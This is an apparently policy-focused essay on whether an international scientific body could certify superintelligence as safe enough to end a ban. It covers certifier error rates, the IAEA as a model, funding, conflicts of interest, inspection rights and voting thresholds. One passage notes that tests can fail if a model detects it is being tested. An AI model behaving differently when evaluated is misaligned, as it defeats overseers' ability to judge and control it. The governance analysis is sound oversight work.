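Besides their political concerns, supporters of a ban have reason to worry about repeated reviews. If a ban ends with the first positive finding, a company that is refused can improve its argument and try again the next year. Each review is then another chance of a mistaken approval, which may be permanent.

The careful certifier in the earlier invented example passed 5% of unsafe systems. If it reviewed the same unsafe proposal every year for ten years, with a constant error rate and independent mistakes, the chance that it would approve the proposal at least once would be about 40%. For the certifier under pressure, which passed 15% of unsafe systems, the chance would be about 80%.

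Pressure can also reverse a refusal within hours. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching *Challenger* in cold weather. After NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers conferred privately and withdrew it, although nobody had shown that the rockets' seals would work in the cold. The shuttle broke apart the next day, and all seven people on board died.

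Someone could reply that the report's writers are much harder to pressure than Thiokol was. Thiokol depended on NASA for business, whereas most of the writers work for universities and research organisations that do not need an AI developer's approval. If a company or a minister pressured them, any of them could resign and explain why. Even without American support for the 2026 edition, the writers published their view that methods of managing AI risk were "improving but insufficient".

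This is a good defence of the writers but a weaker defence of the certificate, because the certificate would depend on the chair alone. The pressure so far has also been mild, because no company's product has depended on the report.

Both fears could be justified. The same judges might refuse a safe system for years to avoid blame, then approve an unsafe one when a government warned that a rival state was about to build its own.

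Most of the argument therefore holds for an assessment, but it fails for a certificate. The authors' competence, freedom from outside control and public record are adequate for summarising research but not for approving superintelligence. An assessment hardly needs the other two premises, because it binds nobody and grants no permission. A certificate needs both, but the United States would probably reject the choice of judges, and nobody can yet show that the judges would approve a superintelligence if it was safe and refuse if it wasn't.

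### Governments

Governments have mostly used the report as background for discussion. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report said that the second edition's findings would inform the summit in India. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private policy dialogue held that July. Participants saw views of AI risk converging across international forums and partly credited the Safety Report and the UN panel's preliminary report. The Safety Report has influenced these discussions, but each government remains free to decide what to do.

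A law can give scientists a formal role without letting them make the final decision. Under the EU's AI Act, the EU's scientific panel can send the European AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, but the European Commission decides whether to act. A law that ended a ban as soon as the International AI Safety Report recorded a consensus would give scientists much more power.

The United States would almost certainly reject such an arrangement under its current policy. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said on behalf of the White House, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that bureaucracies and centralised control would hold back AI adoption, and described some international efforts as either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination. According to Brookings, the United States nevertheless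 signed the summit's closing declaration, after refusing to sign the one in Paris a year earlier.

American officials repeated this position through the year. In June Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but saw potential benefits in working with other countries on "real-world harms" such as cyberattacks and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*. In November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

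But the same administration was also negotiating with China, its main rival in AI. In September the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

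After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Washington therefore seems willing to accept limits it negotiates itself, but not a verdict from a body it does not control. If the two countries shared a testing method, they might one day accept each other's results, which would be easier for both than accepting a finding prepared in London. They would first have to agree on what they were testing. The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", whereas the proposed ban covers only AI that far outperforms all humans.

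China might be more open to an international finding, but not necessarily to one from this report. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But China is also promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries have signed the agreement to establish it, which equals the number of nominated members on the report's advisory panel for 2026.

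### AI developers

The leading American developers already let outsiders test their models, but on terms they have agreed to. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with a US government testing centre in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did so in May 2026. That June, an executive order set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order rules out a mandatory licence, so an American company can take part in testing without giving anyone the power to block a release.

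This record is a poor guide to how companies would treat a binding refusal. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case worried that publishing criticism might discourage developers from sharing such documents, even though their review had no legal force. A refusal that kept a company out of the market would give it a much stronger reason to withhold evidence or attack the judges.

Approval would also create opponents, since the successful company's rivals might claim that the judges had overlooked a flaw or favoured one technical approach. Developers would probably obey a certificate backed by law in the countries where they operate, but their compliance would not show that they trusted the report.

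### Other scientists

Scientists could examine the evidence for themselves, so they would need a certificate less than anyone else. They also disagree about whether superintelligence is a serious danger. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, has called such concerns "complete B.S."

A critic like LeCun might accept a finding of safety but think the certificate was unnecessary. Dobbe would probably reject the finding, since he concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. So researchers with opposite views of the danger could both think the certifier was answering the wrong question.

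Kapoor found it helpful that the first full edition set out where experts disagree, because those subjects often need more research. A certificate would have to reduce those disagreements to a yes or a no. The writers could publish the reasons and the dissent alongside it, but many scientists would rely on that material and mostly ignore the verdict.

Tanner and colleagues report that in July Bengio and his co-chair on the UN panel declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the panel's work of providing evidence. Making the report a certifier would expose it to the same danger, since its finding could end a ban.

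### The public

Americans strongly support independent checks on powerful AI, but they have not settled on whom to trust to carry them out. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle asked who should run advanced systems. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) covers safety reviews, and the Pew Research Center measured confidence in the government and companies. Pew's sample size comes from The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

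| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 US adults, March–April 2025 | Once AI becomes more capable, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" | "None of the above" was the most common answer. Multinational and public-private partnerships led the other options. |
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, 18–19 June 2026 | Support or oppose independent, third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% support, 11% oppose |
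| Verasight | The same | "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" | US government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough to say 56% |
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, 17–23 February 2026 | Confidence in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively" | 67% had little or none |
| Pew Research Center | The same | Confidence in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly" | 59% had little or none |

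None of these questions mentions the International AI Safety Report. Verasight's question about judging a model did not offer independent scientists as an answer. Sargent and colleagues asked who should operate AI, not who should certify it. They also treated "none of the above" as no opinion, although some respondents may have meant that they trusted none of the choices.

Their results are still mildly encouraging for an international body. Of the people who chose one of the arrangements on offer, more than half picked a multinational or public-private partnership. Each extra point of importance that people gave to monitoring, on a ten-point scale, was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing the multinational option over "none of the above". People who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI tended to prefer the US government and private firms, so trust in an international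 certifier could fall as rivalry with China grew.

The Pew figures suggest that trust in a national certifier would depend partly on who was in office. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%. Among Republicans, it fell from 70% to 61%.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 and found that trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind was also divided along party lines, although AI itself was not a polarised issue. When Echo Group, a commercial pollster, asked who should have the most say in how AI is developed, independent scientists came first with only 29%, followed by technology companies and government regulators at 24% each. This is weak evidence, but it gives little reason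 to think that most people would accept a verdict just because scientists had reached it.

The public might welcome a positive finding more readily than the campaign for a ban suggests. The AI Policy Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI safety, polled 1,007 likely voters that June. Most preferred measures for deploying AI safely over either an outright ban or no rules. But they could want safe deployment and still doubt anyone who told them that superintelligence was safe.

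## Rules a certifying body would need

Rules can remove some of the reasons people distrust a certificate, though they cannot make people trust it. Some voters want AI to be safe but doubt everyone who might vouch for it. They would have less reason to doubt a certificate if the rules guaranteed three things that the International AI Safety Report's rules do not: that no government can dismiss the judges, that no applicant pays them, and that they examine the evidence themselves.

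The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already works under some rules of this kind. For decades it has reported whether governments are keeping their promises about nuclear material, and this has often annoyed the governments concerned.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA was founded in 1957, is based in Vienna and has about 180 member states. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them. IAEA inspectors check that these countries are not diverting material from power stations and laboratories. These checks are called safeguards.

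Each country declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit the sites, take their own measurements, and leave seals and cameras so that nobody can move material unnoticed between visits. In the 1980s, inspectors found nothing wrong at Iraq's declared facilities while Iraq was secretly working on a bomb. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed that work, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more kinds of sites in countries that accept it, usually at 24 hours' notice.

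The agency also began to consider intelligence from its member states. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that the agency kept its own ability to check this intelligence, showed it to only a few staff and had them sign nondisclosure agreements.

Every year the IAEA publishes its conclusions about the countries it inspects. If inspectors have wider access and find no sign of diversion or hidden activity, the agency can conclude that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. A little over 70 countries have received this conclusion in recent years. For most others, a clean conclusion covers only the material they declared. An AI certifier could copy this practice, so that the wording of its conclusions shows readers how much its inspectors were able to check.

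The agency's staff draw these conclusions but do not punish anyone. If they suspect a breach, the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, can vote on whether the country has broken its agreement. The Board can then report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

#### Money and staff

Compulsory payments by member states, called assessed contributions, fund most of the IAEA's regular work. Each country's share follows a scale adapted from the UN's, and the United States pays about a quarter. A member that falls two years behind loses its vote unless the other members excuse it. Countries also make voluntary payments, often for purposes they choose.

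The IAEA's Statute forbids the director general and staff from taking instructions from anyone outside the agency. Recruiters must put ability first but also draw staff from many countries, and most professional staff leave after about seven years. However, a country can refuse particular inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it.

#### The dispute over Iraq

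In early 2003 the United States was preparing to invade Iraq, partly on the claim that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. On 7 March the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence of this, and that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Vice-President Dick Cheney said publicly that ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began less than two weeks after the report. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

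When ElBaradei sought a third term as head of the IAEA in 2005, the United States opposed him, found little support and gave way. The agency's largest contributor had failed both to change a finding it disliked and to remove the man who delivered it. But although the IAEA was right, it could not prevent the war. The dispute over ElBaradei's reappointment also shows why the head of a certifying body should not have to seek a second term.

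The IAEA is a better model for running an inspectorate than for judging superintelligence. Its inspectors look for nuclear material, which they can weigh, and they treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a superintelligence would stay under human control. The IAEA also doesn't license reactors as safe, which is the job of national regulators.

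### Members whom governments cannot recall

The certifier could have 33 members serving in a personal capacity, as members of the UN panel do. Anyone could nominate a candidate, but a committee of scientists from national academies would have to confirm the candidate's expertise in a relevant field, such as testing advanced AI, safety engineering or computer security. Each member would serve a single six-year term, and 11 would leave every two years. The other members could remove someone only for misconduct, an undisclosed interest or inability to do the work, and only after a hearing.

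These terms would avoid both the short renewals given to the report's chair and the simultaneous end of every term on the UN panel.

Governments would lose their direct connection to the body, which is a drawback. A member appointed for six years may also fall behind in a field where companies release new models every few months.

Governments might refuse to submit to judges they cannot dismiss. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, addresses this by letting a council of governments, initially the United States and China, recall the head of the treaty's technical body. Both countries would apparently have to agree to a recall, but either could deny the head a second four-year term. A head who wanted a second term would therefore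 have a reason not to offend either country.

A single term removes that pressure. Dismissing members for misconduct gives governments some protection, though not from an honest member with poor judgement. Governments accept the same risk when they appoint judges for long terms.

The expertise test gives power to whoever applies it. Scientists from a few famous universities might not recognise a hospital safety engineer or a researcher from a country without a large AI company as an expert. Publishing the criteria and reserving seats for each region would reduce this danger.

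Because the field is so small, even the rule on employment needs care. Morse and colleagues would bar current government and company employees from their proposed UN expert committee, but not former ones. A certifier could make former company staff wait two years before joining, but it would then lose some recent knowledge of how developers work.

### Money from many governments

The certifier's member states should pay assessed contributions to a budget fixed for five years. They should not be able to reserve their payments for particular projects, and no country should supply more than a fifth of the total. Applicants should pay no fees. A reserve equal to a year's spending would protect the body if a large contributor stopped paying.

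By comparison, the only known contract for writing the report's second edition lasted ten months, and the UN panel depends on a few voluntary donors. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, also wanted a stable funding base, although their panel would only have assessed research. Two of them, Mustafa Suleyman and Dario Amodei, were running AI companies at the time, so secure funding for such a body has had some support within the industry.

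The UK AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million a year. If the certifier cost the same, 33 countries could fund it by paying £2 million each per year. A body with its own inspectors and computers might well cost more, but the expense would still be small for most of these governments.

Taxpayers could reasonably object to paying for checks on products that would make companies rich. Governments could address this by taxing all large AI developers, whether or not they applied for a certificate, and putting the money into general revenue. The certifier's income would then not depend on how many companies applied or how it treated them.

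A more difficult problem is that countries sometimes don't make compulsory payments. Losing a vote is a weak penalty for a government that already plans to leave. The reserve would give the other countries a year to make up the shortfall, and the limit of a fifth would keep the shortfall manageable. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, only members of the governing council would pay assessed contributions, so the United States and China would at first fund the whole regular budget between them. Either country could then deprive the body of money much more easily by refusing to pay.

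### Staff and conflicts of interest

The certifier should employ its own staff, with a limit on the number from any one country and a ban on taking instructions from outside. This would avoid the report's present arrangement, in which employees of one government collate other governments' comments. It would also be expensive, because AI companies can pay experienced researchers far more than an international organisation normally does. Recruiting from many countries also takes time.

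A certifier that refused all borrowed staff might have weaker tests than the UK AI Security Institute already runs. Instead, it could let borrowed specialists help with tests while its own employees interpreted the results. The specialists would still have some influence over the evidence, so the certifier would need to publish what each of them did.

Members and senior staff should publicly declare their interests every year, including research grants, shares and posts at non-profit organisations. A committee with no one from the certifying body on it should decide when a member must stand aside, and should publish its decisions and reasons. The International AI Safety Report's rules don't provide for such a committee.

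Full declarations would intrude on members' privacy and might put off good candidates. Strict recusal could also leave too few members to decide a case. If every grant led to recusal, a company could get a critic removed from its case by giving money to the critic's university department. The committee would need to consider who created a connection and when, and it could reject an application from a company that had tried this.

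Members of the certifying body should have to recuse themselves if they have stated that no evidence could ever justify approval, or if they have promised to approve a particular company's system. Expressing a public opinion about superintelligence in general should not require recusal.

### A right to examine the system

Applicants should have to give the certifier access to their models, training records, internal test results and employees. The certifier should be able to run its own tests and interview employees without their managers present. A company that refused access would not receive a certificate.

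Neither the report's writers nor the UK AI Security Institute has such a right. Pouget and colleagues warn that legal worries and competition could influence which data companies share with an assessor. This limitation is tolerable in a research summary, because its writers can describe what is missing, but a certifier could not responsibly approve a system on evidence its developer had selected.

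Scher and colleagues describe how access might work, with rules that depend on how many calculations it takes to train an AI model. Training runs above 10^24 calculations would be illegal, with some exceptions. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its training code and data before starting. Staff of the technical body could inspect the data under supervision and ask for copies of the model at different stages. Inspectors at the site could not take any data away.

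The draft also protects employees who report violations. It would void any contract term that barred them from speaking to inspectors, and require member states to offer them and their families asylum. Inspectors are more likely to learn about a hidden project from an employee than from documents its managers prepared.

The main argument against strong access is that inspectors might spread the knowledge they are supposed to control. Trager and colleagues note that some countries are believed to have used the IAEA to discover nuclear secrets. A useful training method would be easier to steal than a reactor, since an inspector might remember it. Keeping data on the developer's premises and limiting the number of inspectors would reduce this danger but not remove it.

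Access alone would not make the tests reliable, especially if a model detected that it was being tested. During a ban on development, inspectors could examine only weaker systems and the developer's plans. The certifier could therefore approve a project in stages, with each certificate allowing one limited increase in capability. Each stage would give the certifier some evidence for the next decision, though a system might still become dangerous between stages.

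### Reasons, dissents and the power to withdraw

Before accepting any applications, the certifier should publish the standard it will apply. After each decision, it should publish the evidence, its reasoning, the number of votes on each side and a signed opinion from anyone who disagreed. These requirements go further than the report's rules on dissent and would apply several of the Umeå researchers' proposals to a body with legal power.

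Publication takes time and could reveal trade secrets or ways to defeat a safeguard. The certifier would need to withhold some details, and an outside reviewer should check that it was not also hiding weak evidence.

Named votes could also put members in danger. A scientist in an authoritarian country might face punishment for approving a rival's system or refusing one built at home. Secret votes would protect that scientist, but they would hide members who voted as they were told. A reasonable compromise is to publish names by default and let the committee on interests approve an anonymous opinion when a member faces a credible threat.

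Each certificate should expire after a year unless the certifier renews it. The certifier could also let 11 of its 33 members suspend a certificate for 30 days while everyone examines new evidence. In a similar safeguard from Scher and colleagues, the head of their technical body could change certain limits immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval.

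Investors would dislike paying for a system that 11 people could stop, and a rival state might try to get enough sympathetic members appointed to suspend certificates repeatedly. A ban on suspending a certificate twice over the same evidence would limit this abuse.

An applicant should have to show at each stage that it can shut its system down, because a suspension works only while people can still stop the system.

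### How 33 members might vote

The report's advisory panel had 33 seats in July 2025. If a certifying body had the same number, a two-thirds rule would require 22 votes for approval, and 12 members could block it. A four-fifths rule would require 27 votes, and seven members could block approval. A nine-tenths rule would require 30 votes, and four members could block it.

Suppose each member has a 90% chance of approving a safe system and a 50% chance of approving an unsafe one, because the evidence about the unsafe system is misleading. The table shows how often the body would make a mistake if members judged separately, and if outside pressure determined some of their votes.

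| Invented case | Two-thirds | Four-fifths | Nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe system approved, no fixed votes | 4% | 0.02% | Less than one in a million |
| Unsafe system approved, ten votes fixed in favour | 50% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Safe system refused, no fixed votes | Less than 0.01% | 4% | 42% |
| Safe system refused, four votes fixed against | 0.6% | 57% | 100% |

A two-thirds rule works well when members judge independently. But if one company or government controls ten votes, it needs only 12 of the other 23, and the chance of a wrongful approval rises to one half. A nine-tenths rule protects very well against this, but the body would reject many safe systems, and any four members could block approval indefinitely.

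The threshold for approval should probably be high, because a wrongful approval may be irreversible, while a company can reapply after a wrongful refusal. Four-fifths is a plausible compromise if governments cannot instruct the members. It would work badly if they could, because four hostile votes would block more than half of safe systems. Real members would also share sources and assumptions, so even without outside pressure they would make the same mistake together more often than these figures suggest.

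#### Abstentions and empty seats

The rules must also specify whether the required fraction is calculated from all members or only from those voting for or against. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions and two members not voting. The resolution passed because the Board needed only a majority of those voting for or against. It would have failed under a rule requiring two-thirds of all 35 members, which is 24 votes.

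If a two-thirds rule counted only occupied seats, a government that withdrew its experts in protest could help an application pass. Suppose that 20 of the certifier's 33 members supported an application and 13 opposed it. The application would fail, because two-thirds of 33 is 22. If three opponents then resigned, two-thirds of the remaining 30 members would be 20, and the same supporters could approve it.

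Supporters could use the same rule to block approval. An application with 22 votes in favour and 11 against would pass, but if three supporters left, it would have 19 votes and need 20.

Counting all 33 seats, including empty ones, would keep the threshold from falling when members leave, but every empty seat would then count as a vote against. If three members left, approval by two-thirds would need 22 of the remaining 30, and approval by nine-tenths would need all 30, giving each of them a veto.

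The safest course would be to count all 33 seats and choose substitutes in advance to fill vacancies quickly. A member serving in a personal capacity should also keep the seat if their country leaves. A government's departure would then not directly affect the vote, although the member from that country might still feel pressure to resign.

If the United States left, the certifier could lose funding and might have no right to inspect several of the leading developers, whatever its voting rules. Scher and colleagues try to discourage departure by requiring 12 months' notice and the removal or disabling of large groups of AI chips. They would also allow other countries to use force as a last resort against a state building superintelligence. That threat might deter a small country, but carrying it out against a nuclear power could start a disastrous war.

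### Who would decide under published proposals

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues has the clearest rules for a ban on superintelligence. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. All members would have to agree to any positive decision, and any member could veto the technical body's decisions. Inspectors from both countries would have to give written approval for each training run between the treaty's two thresholds.

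Ending the ban would presumably require amending the treaty, and an amendment takes effect when the council agrees on it. The decision would therefore begin as a joint American and Chinese one. The draft's possible conditions include a record of solving problems in AI alignment (making systems pursue the goals people intend) over several years, and an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work. Governments would decide, though scientists could provide evidence on both points.

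This arrangement reflects where most advanced AI development takes place, but it would also let either of the two countries block an urgent inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory, because such inspections would need the council's unanimous approval. To partly compensate, each country could run its own intelligence effort and would get all the information the technical body receives.

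The limits on calculations are also better suited to enforcing the ban than to deciding when to lift it. An inspector can estimate whether a training run exceeds 10^24 calculations, but that number doesn't show whether the system is safe. The drafters acknowledge that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

Trager and colleagues would leave decisions about individual systems with national regulators. Their proposed International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies or models, after checking that each country had adequate rules and could enforce them. Participating countries could refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

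Their model comes partly from aviation, where the American regulator checks whether other countries meet international safety standards and can keep out airlines from those that don't. Applied to AI, it would let a country with leading developers inspect them itself, without their secrets leaving the country. Countries with few specialists could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

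The proposal works poorly for superintelligence because one country's regulator could approve a system that endangered everyone. The international organisation might have certified that regulator for its good rules without examining the system. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so it would exclude a military project.

Much would depend on the largest markets. Trager and colleagues consider requiring every certified country to impose the trade restrictions, which would make enforcement automatic. They warn that if one key country left, others might follow until the stronger agreement collapsed. Two of the co-authors worked for Microsoft, which had an interest in how much access an international inspectorate would get. This is a reason to examine the paper's choice of national regulators over such an inspectorate, though concern about stolen secrets is still a good argument for that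 choice.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes monitoring that ranges from countries reporting on themselves to international inspections of large data centres. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Suleyman and colleagues, also writing in 2023, wanted their panel to have no regulatory authority, so it would not have certified anything.

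| Proposal | Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Whether a medium-sized training run may start | American and Chinese inspectors, who must both agree |
| Scher and colleagues | Whether to change or end the ban | The Executive Council, unanimously |
| Trager and colleagues | Whether a company may develop or release a model | The national regulator |
| Trager and colleagues | Whether a country regulates AI adequately | The International AI Organization |
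| Suleyman and colleagues | None, because the panel only assesses evidence | Governments make any later decisions |

### Three possible arrangements

A government that wanted to make safety certification the way to end a ban on superintelligence could add certification to the report's mandate, set up a separate certifier that used the report as evidence, or negotiate a treaty to create a new certifying body.

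| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The report certifies | The writers and secretariat already exist | It would need new rules, members, money and powers, and might lose its value as an assessment |
| The report informs a separate certifier | Scientists could describe disagreement without granting permission | Governments might ignore the report, or accept different national certificates |
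| A new treaty body certifies | It could have inspectors and legal powers in many countries | Governments would have to negotiate it, and powerful ones could demand vetoes |

Before the report could certify systems, governments would have to replace its method of appointment, funding, host and voting rules, and give it a right of inspection. Little of the present organisation would remain, so giving it the role would be slower than it looks. The new role would also make developers less open. Suleyman and colleagues wanted their panel to protect companies' intellectual property so that developers would feel comfortable sharing detailed information, but a developer has less reason to share it with a body that can keep it out of the market.

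A separate certifier would let the report remain blunt about uncertainty. The certifier should have to respond publicly to the report's conclusions and explain any disagreement, but it should not have to follow them, because the report's chair could then control the ban indirectly. National regulators could do the certifying under a system like the one Trager and colleagues propose, with the International AI Organization checking their standards. That would be sensible for ordinary advanced models, but much less so for a system whose failure could harm every country.

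A treaty body is the better choice for superintelligence itself, although setting one up could take many years. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA was founded in 1957, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which greatly expanded its inspections, did not take effect until 1970. AI could advance a long way in a similar period.

An effective worldwide ban would need an international agreement, and governments could create the certifier in the same negotiations. They would have to do so before a developer applied to build superintelligence, because otherwise each country would favour rules that helped its own companies. The International AI Safety Report could continue as an assessment and supply evidence to the certifier.

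The choice of members would probably be the hardest part to negotiate. The Trump administration prefers direct talks with China, so it might accept a council of just the United States and China more readily than one of 33 independent experts. Other countries would then have no vote on a decision that affects them.
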